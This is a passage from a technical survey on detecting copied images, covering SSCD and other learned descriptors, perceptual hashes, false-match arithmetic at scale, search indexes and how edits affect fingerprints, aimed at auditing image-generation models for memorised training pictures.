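General encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 therefore measure a different kind of similarity from SSCD. CLIP matches images with captions, so it places two photographs that fit the same caption near each other. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared such encoders by looking up edited product photographs in a gallery of 98,985 images. They set each match threshold so that about 1% of queries with no original in the gallery produced a match.

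| Descriptor | Original ranked first | Original ranked first and above threshold | Matched another photo of the same product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 92.9% | 72.5% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2 (larger version) | 87.2% | 65.3% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 86.4% | 40.1% | 0.2% |

OpenCLIP usually ranked the right picture first, but a threshold strict enough to exclude merely similar pictures also excluded more than half of the originals it had found. Its focus on subjects therefore caused more missed copies than false matches. SSCD matched different photographs of the same product slightly more often than the general encoders did, and Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may mistake two photographs of the same landmark for copies. The entropy term reduces these false matches but does not eliminate them.

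SSCD's lead over general encoders depends on the collection. Kazempourradi and colleagues also calculated average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 100 for a perfect detector. On the product photographs, SSCD scored 76.3 and the smaller DINOv2 70.3. On a sample from DISC2021, the benchmark that Douze and colleagues built, the scores were 79.5 and 44.4. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the edits in DISC2021 come from the same software library that developers used to train copy detectors. The benchmark therefore favours SSCD, and its advantage will probably be smaller elsewhere.

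### Pooling, whitening and score normalization

SSCD's network, a ResNet-50, computes 2,048 features for each part of the picture. Pooling combines a feature's values *a*₁ to *a*ₙ from the *n* parts into one number. Classifiers usually take the average, whereas SSCD takes a generalised mean (GeM):

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}a_m^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 the generalised mean is the plain average, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. SSCD uses *p* = 3. If a feature has the value 4 in one quarter of the picture and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1 and the generalised mean is about 2.5. A distinctive detail in one place therefore counts for more than it would in a plain average. A final linear projection then reduces the 2,048 pooled numbers to 512.

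Pooling discards the location of each feature in the image. Pizzi and colleagues recovered it by skipping the pooling for one image of a matching pair, which left a separate descriptor for each location. They compared these with the other image's pooled descriptor to produce a heat map of the shared area. An auditor can use this map to see whether a match comes from the subject or the background.

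Whitening rotates and rescales the descriptors so that their numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. Otherwise, a few highly variable numbers would dominate every comparison. SSCD benefits less from whitening because its entropy term already spreads the descriptors out during training. Whitening raised SSCD's average precision from 47.8 to 50.4, and raised the same network's from 26.8 to 33.0 when it was trained without the entropy term.

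Whitening matters more when the software reduces descriptors to bits. The hash in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* converts 768 DINOv2 numbers to 96 whitened ones and keeps only their signs. If a number were positive for 90% of images, two unrelated pictures would agree on that bit 82% of the time instead of 50%. If two numbers always rose and fell together, the second bit would add no information.

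Score normalization corrects for pictures that resemble almost everything. The software compares a query *q* with a background collection of unrelated images and finds the three most similar, *b*₁ to *b*₃. It then subtracts their mean similarity from the similarity between *q* and a gallery image *r*:

$$\hat s(q,r)=s(q,r)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}s(q,b_i)$$

If a photograph of a plain white mug has a similarity of 0.60 to a gallery image and a mean similarity of 0.55 to its nearest background images, subtracting the mean gives a corrected score of 0.05. An unusual street scene with values of 0.50 and 0.15 scores 0.35, so it ranks above the mug after the correction. The correction need not slow the search. The software appends the negative of the mean to the query's descriptor and a 1 to every gallery descriptor, so the dot product of the query and gallery descriptors is the corrected score.

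The correction raised the average precision of the main SSCD model on DISC2021 from 61.5 to 72.5. Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* that its recall at 90% precision rose from 38.3% to 63.1%. Pizzi and colleagues caution that normalization can hide matches for content that resembles the background collection. This is a particular risk in an output audit, because the pictures a model is most likely to memorize are common on the web and may well be in the background collection too, in which case the correction would lower the scores of true matches. Corrected scores also need their own threshold, because the subtraction changes what a score of 0.35 means.

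### What each change adds

Pizzi and colleagues started from SimCLR and added their changes one at a time. The table shows average precision on DISC2021 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Change | Average precision | With score normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 128 numbers | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| GeM pooling | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Strong blur in training | 14.1 | 26.0 |
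| Lower temperature | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| 512 numbers instead of 128 | 27.5 | 43.5 |
| Linear projection | 33.0 | 51.6 |
| Entropy term | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| Rotation, text, emoji and JPEG in training | 55.5 | 71.0 |
| Mixed images in training | 56.8 | 72.2 |

The entropy term adds 17.4 points, more than any other change. Part of that gain comes from making a short descriptor work well. Without the term, the 512 numbers after the projection scored 33.0, compared with 39.8 for the network's 2,048 pooled numbers. With the term, the short descriptor scores 10.6 points higher than the longer one did without it.

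SSCD found nearly every original that SimCLR found. SSCD alone ranked the correct original first for 39.0% of the queries, and SimCLR alone did so for 0.3%. SimCLR often matched pictures with the same kind of damage, such as one blurry or grainy image with another.

### Checking matches with local features

Pizzi and colleagues list collages as another weakness of SSCD. If a copied photograph fills only a small part of a larger picture, the whole picture's descriptor mostly reflects the rest. As a rough model, suppose a picture's descriptor were the average of its regions' descriptors, weighted by area, and unrelated regions had orthogonal descriptors. A photograph that filled half of a two-picture collage would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it, but one that filled a tenth would have only 0.11. When Kazempourradi and colleagues placed photographs at half size on top of other photographs,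 the best descriptor ranked the original first in 58% of cases, and no perceptual hash found any of the originals.

Forensic systems therefore often add a second stage, which compares the two images piece by piece:

1. The software finds keypoints in both images, which are distinctive spots such as corners, and computes a small descriptor of the area around each.
2. It pairs keypoints across the two images whose descriptors are similar.
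3. It looks for one geometric transformation that explains many of these pairs at once.

A common choice in the third step is a transformation that allows resizing by a factor *c*, rotation by an angle θ, and a shift by *t*ₓ and *t*ᵧ:

$$x'=c\,(x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta)+t_x,\qquad y'=c\,(x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta)+t_y$$

Each keypoint pair supplies two equations, one for *x*′ and one for *y*′, so two pairs are enough to determine the four unknowns. A method called RANSAC picks two pairs at random, calculates the transformation, and counts how many other pairs fit it. After many attempts, it keeps the transformation that fits the most pairs, which are called inliers. Both picks are correct about once in four attempts if half of the pairs are correct, but only about once in a hundred if a tenth are. *Recent Advance in Content-based Image Retrieval*, a 2017 survey, warns that RANSAC requires a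 lot of computation when few pairs are correct.

This method can find partial copies because it ignores keypoints that don't fit a common transformation. If someone pastes a dog from a photograph onto a beach, the keypoints on the dog all fit one transformation, and the method discards those on the beach. The dog can be small, provided it has enough detail to produce keypoints.

The user must also decide how far a keypoint may lie from its predicted position and still count as an inlier. *Mathematical Analysis of Image Matching Techniques* (2026) notes that a smaller allowed error makes the check stricter but rejects more pairs. Crops and resized copies follow the transformation almost exactly, but a generated near-replica may not, because the model can shift details slightly when reproducing them. An output audit therefore probably needs a larger limit.

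The main drawback of matching keypoints is the time it takes. Szilvasy, Mazaré and Douze (2024), in *Vector search with small radiuses*, compared 100,000 Flickr images with 10 million others. Their machine could check the keypoints of 85 image pairs per second, so checking all 10¹² pairs would have taken 373 years. They instead used SSCD to shortlist the closest pairs. Checking a shortlist of a million pairs at the same speed takes a little over three hours.

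The shortlist also improves accuracy, because the keypoint check can match unrelated images, but few unrelated pairs pass both stages. However, a partial copy that the first stage misses never reaches the second. To find such copies, an auditor has to accept a longer shortlist or cut the images into regions before computing descriptors.

Szilvasy and colleagues required at least 10 keypoint pairs for a match. Their relaxed rule also required 25% of these to be inliers, and their strict rule required 75%. Image pairs that passed the relaxed rule were clearly similar, and those that passed the strict rule looked like neighbouring frames of one video. Such frames are not copies under the criterion of a shared two-dimensional source. Geometric agreement is therefore good evidence that two images show the same thing, but it doesn't prove that one derives from the other.

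A second stage can also compensate for a first stage that is poor at recognising copies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) looked for repeated pages among 400,000 scanned documents. They used CLIP to retrieve ten candidates for each page, and counted a pair as a duplicate only if it had at least 100 matched keypoints and sufficiently similar text. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, every match was correct and recall was 82.9%. They deliberately counted two forms with the same layout but different entries as duplicates. Such forms resemble the shop templates that diffusion models memorize.

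Kazempourradi and colleagues had less success with geometric checks. Using the smaller DINOv2, they found 61.2% of edited copies without a check and 60.9% with one, when the check allowed no more false matches in the sample used to set the thresholds. Requiring 12 inliers reduced false matches on new queries from 180 to 104 out of 26,820, but recall fell slightly, to 60.4%. Most of the remaining errors were product variants, such as phone cases for different models with the same artwork, which also match geometrically.

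That result is a reason for caution when such variants must be told apart, but it is weaker evidence against geometric checks in an output audit. Under Somepalli and colleagues' definition, a generated phone case with artwork from a training image would count as a copy, so the auditor would want the match.

### Later descriptors and matchers

Some newer work makes descriptors smaller. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024) describes a small network trained to imitate a larger copy detector. For each image, the small network learned to match the similarities the larger one computed between that image and a stored set of others, rather than the larger one's exact descriptor. An extra loss pushed the image's descriptor away from that of the most similar non-copy, such as a photograph of the same place from another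 angle. With 64 numbers per image, average precision was 5.0 points higher than with the baseline method. At four bytes per number, that descriptor is 256 bytes, compared with 2,048 for SSCD.

Lu and colleagues train the network on which parts of two copies match, whereas SSCD's training uses only the fact that the images match. Their software tracks every pixel through the edits to calculate how much each small patch in one version overlaps with each patch in the other. If 48% of a patch in one version comes from a certain patch in the other, training pushes the network to give that pair a correspondingly large share of the first patch's similarity.

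For descriptors, the improvement is modest. The new descriptor scored 70.5 on DISC2021, nine points more than SSCD, but with score normalization the results were almost equal, at 72.6 for the new descriptor and 72.5 for SSCD. The new descriptor still had higher recall at 90% precision, 68.4% compared with 63.1%.

The patch information helped much more in a matcher, a network that receives both images at once and decides whether they match. It raised the matcher's average precision by 12.6 points, to 83.5, but the descriptor's by only 1.6. This is probably because a matcher can compare individual patches, whereas a descriptor has to compress them into one list of numbers before any comparison. With larger inputs and several crops per image, the matcher's average precision reached 88.7.

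A matcher could replace the keypoint check in the second stage but not the descriptor in the first, because it has to process each pair of images separately. An auditor computes a descriptor once per image and can reuse it in every comparison.

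## Matching at scale and the price of tolerance

A looser threshold finds copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also matches more pairs of unrelated images. The number of these false matches grows with the number of comparisons. In an audit of a text-to-image model, checking 10,000 generated images against 2 billion training images takes 2 × 10¹³ comparisons, so an error that occurs once in a billion comparisons still produces 20,000 false matches.

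### False matches in an ideal hash

Suppose each of a hash's 64 bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of all the others. Comparing the hashes of two unrelated images is then like tossing 64 fair coins, and on average 32 bits differ. The chance that at most *t* bits differ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{64}{k}$$

For *t* = 4, the sum is 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121. Dividing by 2⁶⁴, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows the expected number of false matches in an output audit of 10,000 images and in a training-set audit, which compares each of the 2 billion images with every other (2 × 10¹⁸ pairs).

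| Largest distance accepted | Chance per pair | Output audit | Training-set audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.002 | 230 |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.7 | 74,000 |
| 6 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | 90 | 9 million |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,600 | 560 million |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 200,000 | 20 billion |

Raising the distance threshold from 4 to 10 multiplies the number of false matches by about 270,000. At a threshold of 4, the training-set audit would wrongly discard at most 74,000 images, or 0.004% of the collection. At a threshold of 10, each generated image in the output audit would have 20 false matches on average.

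The same arithmetic applies to recognising people. Daugman (2004), in *How Iris Recognition Works*, gives the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* unrelated patterns as

$$P_N=1-(1-P_1)^N$$

where *P*₁ is the chance for a single comparison. A face recogniser that wrongly accepts only 0.1% of pairs has an 18% chance of a false match among 200 faces and an 86% chance among 2,000. Daugman therefore tightens the threshold as the gallery grows. For the ideal 64-bit hash and 10,000 queries, the largest distance with less than one expected false match is 7 in a gallery of a million images and 4 in a gallery of 2 billion.

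Comparing several versions of each image also increases false matches. If an auditor tries eight mirrored and rotated versions of each query, the number of false matches at a distance of 4 rises from 0.7 to about 6. Daugman compared irises in seven relative rotations and kept the closest match for each pair, which lowered the average share of differing bits between different irises from about 0.5 to 0.458.

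### Effective bits

The bits of real hashes are not independent. If one part of a photograph is bright, the part next to it probably is too, so some bits partly repeat the information in others. Daugman's iris codes have 2,048 bits. If these were independent, the share of differing bits between two irises would have a standard deviation of 0.011. The measured value was almost three times as large, which is what 249 independent bits would produce.

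The general formula for this effective number of bits is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

where *p* is the average share of bits that differ between unrelated images and *s* is the standard deviation of that share. With *p* = 0.5, this is 0.25/*s*². The estimate is quite stable for irises: *Iris Recognition* (2020) reports that Daugman later obtained 244 from 200 billion comparisons.

McKeown and Buchanan measured *s* for perceptual hashes on about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs. The effective bits in the table follow from their measurements.

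| Hash | Actual bits | *s* | Effective bits | Differing bits in the closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256 | 0.0321 | 243 | 10 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.0600 | 69 | 5 |
| pHash | 64 | 0.0649 | 59 | 6 |
| Block-mean hash | 256 | 0.0785 | 41 | 2 |
| Wavelet hash | 64 | 0.1241 | 16 | 0 |

The block-mean hash is four times as long as pHash but has fewer effective bits, probably because neighbouring blocks tend to be similarly bright. pHash and PDQ use coefficients that each describe a different wave pattern and overlap much less.

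Losing five bits makes an accidental exact match between two pHashes 32 times as likely. At a distance of 10, the output audit would produce roughly 700,000 false matches instead of 200,000. For the wavelet hash, two unrelated images would have the same hash once in 65,536 comparisons, which would produce about 300 million false matches even with no tolerance.

PDQ allows much more tolerance. Because it has 243 effective bits, an auditor could accept pairs that differ in a quarter of their bits and expect about 0.03 false matches in the output audit. The same rule would produce about 770 million false matches with an ideal 64-bit hash. In practice, PDQ loses some of this advantage because crops can change a larger share of its bits than of pHash's.

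### Why close false matches are more common than the model predicts

The standard deviation describes typical pairs of unrelated images, but false matches come from the few pairs whose hashes are unusually close. The closest pair of PDQ hashes in the Flickr sample differed in only 10 of 256 bits. If PDQ behaved like 243 coin tosses, the chance of a pair this close would be below 1 in 10⁵⁰ per comparison. The closest pair of pHash hashes differed in 6 bits. If pHash behaved like 59 coin tosses, the chance of finding any pair that close in the whole sample would be less than 1%.

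Plain backgrounds cause some of the excess. If a million photographs were spread evenly over the 65,536 codes of a 16-bit hash, each code would have about 15 images. McKeown and Buchanan found 5,527 images that shared one wavelet hash. That group contains 15 million identical pairs, twice as many as an even spread would produce in the whole collection. pHash also has this weakness, and Aubin and colleagues found unrelated small objects on uniform backgrounds whose hashes differed by only one bit.

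Shared borders also make the hashes of unrelated images more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan added a black border 30 pixels wide to every photograph, the average share of differing bits between unrelated images fell from 0.49 to 0.43 for pHash and from 0.49 to 0.30 for the wavelet hash. The average for NeuralHash barely changed. Under the coin-toss model fitted to pHash's new average and spread, a distance of 10 or less is about a thousand times as likely as before. Many web images have similar borders, such as the black bars around a film still.

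pHash's median rule makes a smaller contribution. Because every hash has 32 ones, two random hashes are within a distance of 4 about 3.7 times as often as the ideal model predicts, even though the standard deviation hardly changes.

Some of the "false" matches may also be correct. McKeown and Buchanan removed only byte-identical files from their collection, so resaved copies of the same image could remain. Their sample covered about one in 10,000 of all possible pairs, so if the collection contained 10,000 near-duplicate pairs, the sample would include one on average. The only way to tell whether the closest pairs are errors is to look at them.

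The coin-toss model works much better for irises. In 9.1 million comparisons, Daugman found no two different irises whose codes differed in less than about a third of their bits, and the tail of the distribution closely followed the model. Iris texture forms largely at random, and camera noise sets the bits of a badly focused image, so two blurry irises don't produce similar codes. Photographs have much more in common, including white backgrounds, frames and centred subjects. For an image hash, the model is therefore better used as a lower limit on false matches than as a forecast.

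Chance accounts for even fewer of the false matches between descriptors. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity above 0.75 less than once in 10⁹⁰ comparisons, so SSCD's false matches are almost all between images that resemble each other in some way. In *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022) examined the errors of a leading entry in the competition based on DISC2021 and found that the false matches often showed the same object or face from a slightly different viewpoint. No formula can predict how many look-alikes a collection contains, so estimates of SSCD's precision come from benchmarks.

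### What 90% precision means

Auditors who use SSCD often set the threshold at 0.75. This number comes from the model's code page, *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection (SSCD)*, which reports 90% precision on DISC2021 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.75. That precision depends on how common copies are in the benchmark, where 10,000 of the 50,000 queries are copies of an image in the gallery.

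Suppose SSCD finds 60% of the copies at this threshold, or 6,000. At 90% precision, it also produces about 667 false matches. If these all come from the 40,000 queries without a copy, the false-positive rate is 1.7%.

Now suppose an auditor checks 10,000 generated images and the true copying rate is 0.1%. SSCD finds 6 of the 10 near-replicas, but it also flags 1.7% of the other 9,990 images, or about 167. Precision falls to 6 in 173, or 3.5%. In general, with a recall *r*, a false-positive rate *f* and a share π of true copies,

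$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The assumed recall *r* does not affect the auditor's precision, because for a fixed precision on the benchmark, a lower recall implies proportionally fewer false matches. At the 38.3% recall that Lu and colleagues list for SSCD without score normalization, the auditor would find about 4 of the 10 near-replicas along with 106 false matches, and precision would still be 3.5%.

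This calculation assumes a gallery of a million images, as in DISC2021. A gallery of 2 billion gives 2,000 times as many chances for a false match. If every comparison were equally likely to produce one, each generated image would have about 34 false matches on average, and a flag would be almost no evidence of copying. In practice, common subjects such as landmarks would produce many false matches, and unusual scenes would produce few.

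Douze and colleagues removed the most obvious pairs of look-alikes from the benchmark's gallery because nobody could say for certain whether they were copies. This probably makes precision look better than it would be in an audit of an unfiltered web crawl. They also made the edits harder than those typical of real platforms, so recall on simple resized copies should be higher than on the benchmark.

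A threshold that is too loose for auditing outputs can work well in a training set, where copies are far more common. Aubin and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.75 to remove 5.22 million images from MONET. When they inspected random pairs at different similarities, those above the threshold were consistently near-duplicates, except for templates such as charts with the same design but different data.

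A high share of copies in a test set can make a weak detector look good. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) tested their method on 10,000 samples, of which uncompressed CLIP descriptors marked 9,000 as near-duplicates. A program that labelled every sample a duplicate would have had a precision of 90% on this test. Webster and colleagues attribute the high precision they measured to this imbalance.

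An auditor can deal with low precision by raising the threshold or by checking the flagged images. In the million-image gallery example, a person could check all 173 flagged outputs fairly quickly. With 34 false matches for each of 10,000 outputs, the auditor would need a second automatic stage, which Pizzi and colleagues say is often necessary for high precision.

### Searching without comparing every pair

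At a billion hash comparisons per second, a computer would finish the output audit's 2 × 10¹³ comparisons in under six hours, but it would need 63 years to compare 2 billion training images with each other. Auditors therefore use a search index, which limits each query to a small set of candidates.

The simplest index is a hash table, which immediately returns every image with a given hash. To find hashes within a distance of 4, the software can cut each 64-bit hash into five pieces and build a table for each piece. Four differing bits can affect at most four pieces, so at least one piece must match exactly, and the search misses nothing within that distance. If the bits were independent, this would leave about 1.5 million candidates per query instead of 2 billion. A distance of 10 requires eleven pieces of five or six bits each, which would leave about 400 million candidates. Raising the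 tolerance therefore makes the search slower as well as less precise.

Locality-sensitive hashing reduces the work further by accepting some misses. One version chooses a few bit positions at random and groups images that agree on all of them, then repeats this with other positions in further tables. If two copies agree in one table with probability *p*, the chance that they meet in at least one of *L* tables is

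$$1-(1-p)^L$$

An index might use 30 tables, each built on 24 of the 64 positions. Two hashes at a distance of 4 agree on all 24 positions in a given table 14% of the time, so the index finds 99% of such pairs. At a distance of 10, they agree only 0.56% of the time, and the index finds 15%. Each query also returns about 3,600 unrelated candidates, again assuming independent bits. An auditor who set the threshold to 10 with this index would miss most of the pairs near the threshold without any warning. For descriptors, the software can build the tables from random hyperplanes like those in NeuralHash.

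Large descriptor collections more often use approximate nearest-neighbour search. Webster and colleagues combined two common techniques to search LAION-2B:

1. An inverted file divides the descriptors into groups around typical examples, in this case 65,536 of them. The software compares a query only with the descriptors in the nearest one or few groups. With 2 billion images, a group has about 30,000 members on average.
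2. Product quantization compresses each descriptor by cutting it into pieces and replacing each piece with the closest of 256 standard values. Each piece then takes up one byte.

Two billion SSCD descriptors would take about 4 terabytes at 2,048 bytes each, but only 32 gigabytes if compressed to 16-byte codes. Webster and colleagues reduced their CLIP descriptors from 1,024 numbers to 128 before compressing them in this way. They searched the whole collection in several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

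Both techniques can miss copies. An edited copy may fall into a neighbouring group that the software doesn't search, and compression can make a copy seem further away than an unrelated image. Webster and colleagues found between 625 and 682 million duplicates in the same collection depending on which of three indexes they used, although part of that difference comes from the underlying descriptors. They measured how much an index misses by comparing its nearest neighbours with those from an exhaustive search for a small set of queries. An output audit that finds little copying needs a similar check, because a search that misses a copy gives the same result as a search on an original image.

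Limiting the number of neighbours retrieved can also hide matches. Aubin and colleagues retrieved 64 neighbours for each image, more than the largest group of near-duplicates they observed. But some pictures occur thousands of times in LAION-2B. If a collection still contained all those copies, near-identical ones would fill the list and leave no room for cropped or recoloured versions.

### How matches chain together

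After a training-set audit finds matching pairs, the software must group them and decide which images to keep. Aubin and colleagues used union-find, which merges two groups whenever an image in one matches an image in the other. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group even if A and C don't match.

Linking A to C through B is useful when B is a cropped version of A and C is the same crop with a new colour scheme, because a direct comparison of A and C would miss the copy. But each link can move further from the original picture. With a threshold of 10 bits, A and C can differ by up to 20 bits, and one more link can raise the difference to 30, close to the average of 32 for unrelated images. With SSCD's threshold of 0.75, two images that both match a third can have a cosine similarity as low as 0.125 to each other.

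Accidental matches can link unrelated images into one very large group. In a random network, most members join a single giant group once they average more than about one link each. For an ideal 64-bit hash and 2 billion images, the average number of false matches per image is about 0.6 at a distance of 8, 3.5 at a distance of 9, and 20 at a distance of 10. Merging all pairs within a distance of 10 would therefore put nearly the whole collection into one group, and a developer who kept one image per group would have almost nothing left to train on.

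Webster and colleagues used a different procedure that also allows chaining. Their program goes through the images in order and assigns each image's representative to its later matches, so C can inherit A's representative through B. A safer rule is to delete an image only if it directly matches the one being kept. This leaves some true duplicates in place, but ensures that every deleted image is within the threshold distance of the kept one.

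### Three ways to decide

A fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to every query, although some images have many more look-alikes than others. A ratio rule compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest images, and accepts the match only if the nearest is clearly closer. Score normalization subtracts the query's average similarity to its closest background images from the match's similarity score.

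The following hypothetical cases show how the rules differ. The fixed threshold is 0.75, the ratio must be below 0.8, and the adjusted score must be above 0.3. The ratios use straight-line distances, which equal √(2 − 2*c*) for descriptors of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*.

| Query | Nearest and second-nearest similarity | Background similarity | Fixed threshold | Ratio | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
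| Near-replica, original in gallery once | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.25 | Match | 0.53, match | 0.55, match |
| Heavily altered near-replica | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.20 | Missed | 0.77, match | 0.35, match |
| New picture of a plain mug | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.70 | False match | 0.98, no match | 0.08, no match |
| Near-replica, original in gallery 500 times | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.25 | Match | 0.98, missed | 0.55, match |
| The same, with copies in the background set | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.78 | Match | 0.98, missed | 0.02, missed |

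The ratio rule rejects the mug because many gallery images are about equally close to it. But it rejects photographs that are repeated many times in the gallery for the same reason, and a model is most likely to memorize those. The rule is therefore a poor choice for an output audit unless the auditor first removes duplicates from the gallery or compares the nearest image with one much further down the list.

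The adjusted score avoids this problem if the background collection contains no copies of the memorized pictures. Papakipos and colleagues found that score normalization had a significant effect in the competition's leading entries. Subtracting the same amount from the scores of all of a query's candidates cannot change their ranking, so the gain comes entirely from making scores comparable between queries.

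Compressing the index can require another matching rule. Webster and colleagues found that a fixed threshold didn't work well with their index because an image's distance to its own compressed code was not zero and varied between groups. They used that distance as a reference and accepted a neighbour if its distance to the query was less than 1% away from the reference. Exact duplicates pass because they share the same code. An edited copy may have a different code, so the rule can reject it even when the search has found it.

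## Controlled tests of which edits a fingerprint survives

An auditor can loosen the matching threshold only so far before there are too many false matches, so an edited copy is detected only if the edit doesn't move its fingerprint too far from the original's. Researchers measure this shift by editing images themselves and comparing each edited version's fingerprint with the original's.

### Mean distances on 250,000 photographs

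McKeown and Buchanan picked 250,000 photographs at random from the million Flickr photographs they had also used to compare unrelated pairs. They made seven versions of each, with a single edit per version. The table shows the mean number of bits that changed, with the share of the hash in brackets. The last row gives the mean distance between two unrelated photographs, at which a hash can no longer reveal a copy.

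| Edit | PDQ (256 bits) | pHash (64 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved as a JPEG at quality 30 | 2.4 (1%) | 0.3 (1%) | 0.8 (1%) |
| Enlarged to 150% | 6.1 (2%) | 0.1 (<1%) | 0.3 (<1%) |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18.5 (7%) | 1.6 (2%) | 7.8 (8%) |
| Small watermark in the corner | 26.3 (10%) | 7.9 (12%) | 5.3 (6%) |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83.3 (33%) | 10.8 (17%) | 5.8 (6%) |
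| Black border of 30 pixels added | 101.1 (39%) | 17.0 (27%) | 7.3 (8%) |
| Mirrored | 127.4 (50%) | 31.4 (49%) | 27.1 (28%) |
| Unrelated photograph | 128.0 (50%) | 31.4 (49%) | 47.7 (50%) |

Recompression and enlargement barely change any of the three hashes. PDQ and pHash are useless for matching mirrored images, as expected from how pHash is computed. Crops and borders affect those two hashes more than recompression and enlargement do, but less than mirroring. They change NeuralHash about as much as a small watermark does.

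Recompression changed a third of a bit of the pHash on average, but for at least one photograph it changed 30 of the 64 bits, almost as many as differ between unrelated pictures. Very plain images are the most likely to change this much because their hashes are unstable.

Dalins and colleagues, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on harsher versions of several of these edits, using 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations. They counted a copy as found if at most 30 of its hash's 256 bits differed from the original's, the limit PDQ's developers suggest for confident matches.

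### Resizing and recompression

Resizing rarely prevents a match with any of the three hashes, as long as enough pixels remain. Enlarging photographs left 94% of their pHashes unchanged, and saving them as low-quality JPEGs left 84% unchanged. Enlarging changed the PDQ hash of almost every photograph, but the average change was six bits, far below the limit of 30. In the police test by Dalins and colleagues, 99.96% of images saved in another format still matched, and 94.85% kept an identical hash.

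Very small copies are harder to match. PDQ matched nearly all thumbnails with a longer side of 256 pixels and most of those with 128, but missed many at 64 pixels and became unreliable at 32. The software works on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, and a 32-pixel thumbnail has too little detail to fill it. pHash needs only 32 by 32 pixels, which probably explains why 96-pixel thumbnails changed its hash by less than two bits.

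NeuralHash values changed more for these thumbnails than for a crop. The network takes images of 360 by 360 pixels, and a thumbnail enlarged to that size is very blurred. This weakness is unlikely to matter for training images several hundred pixels wide, so an auditor concerned only with resizing has little reason to prefer a neural network to pHash.

### Crops, borders and rotations

The fingerprints differ much more clearly under cropping. After McKeown and Buchanan's crop, which keeps 81% of the picture, the median distance was 10 bits for pHash, 84 for PDQ and 5 for NeuralHash. An auditor who wants to find half of these crops must set each fingerprint's match threshold at least that high.

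For pHash, a limit of 10 bits would produce hundreds of thousands of false matches in an audit that compares 10,000 generated images with 2 billion training images. The coin-toss model predicts a number of the same order of magnitude for PDQ at 84 bits. PDQ's longer hash therefore has no advantage for crops, because cropping uses up all the extra tolerance that the additional bits allow. For NeuralHash at 5 bits, the model predicts less than one false match, although real photographs collide more often than the model suggests.

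Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on crops that kept a random share of each image around its centre. Removing less than 5% of the image was enough to push the distance past PDQ's usual limit of 30 bits, and with about 20% removed, the distances were close to those for unrelated images. Rotating an image by more than about 5° had much the same effect.

They also tried PDQ's option to produce extra hashes for mirrored and rotated versions of each picture. This helps little with crops, because a cropped copy is neither mirrored nor rotated, so none of the extra hashes matches it better than the ordinary one.

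Even with the extra hashes, the closest one was about 57 bits away on average, nearly twice the limit. Accepting such copies would mean raising the limit to almost 60, which Dalins and colleagues expected to add false matches. The average also stayed near 57 however much of the picture they removed, which is puzzling because heavily cropped images should be nearly as far away as unrelated ones. The closest of eight unrelated hashes would be about 116 bits away by chance. The 57-bit average is therefore a weak basis for choosing a threshold.

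Adding a border has the opposite effect to cropping, because the picture then fills less of the frame. A border is easier to undo, since a crop discards part of the picture that no preprocessing can restore. The ISCC Image-Code, a standardised hash that resembles pHash, trims uniform borders before it computes any coefficients.

Learned descriptors tolerate much heavier cropping. Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to 70% of each side, or about half the area, and searched for the originals in their gallery of product photographs. SSCD ranked the original first for 98% of the queries, the smaller DINOv2 model for 91%, the ISCC code for 12%, and PDQ for 0%.

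However, ranking the original first is easier than passing a strict threshold. When Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold to accept one in ten million unrelated pairs, the best copy detector found 75.5% of the copies across all the edits in that benchmark, and DINOv2 found 65.0%.

A low miss rate can also come from a detector that matches nearly everything. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural fingerprints on mild edits of 150 images, and counted two images as a match if at most 20% of their fingerprint bits differed. After a light crop, NeuralHash missed none of the copies, and SSCD, adapted to this rule, missed 2%. C-PDQ, a network trained to resist small changes to the pixels, missed no copies under any of the mild edits, but it also matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images sampled.

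### Logos and text

McKeown and Buchanan added a watermark with a logo, some text and a web address, a tenth as high as the image. It changed the PDQ hash by 26 bits on average, just within the limit of 30 for a match. Dalins and colleagues added an opaque police logo a quarter the length of the image's shorter side, and slightly more than half of the copies exceeded the limit. A square logo of that size covers about 6% of a square image.

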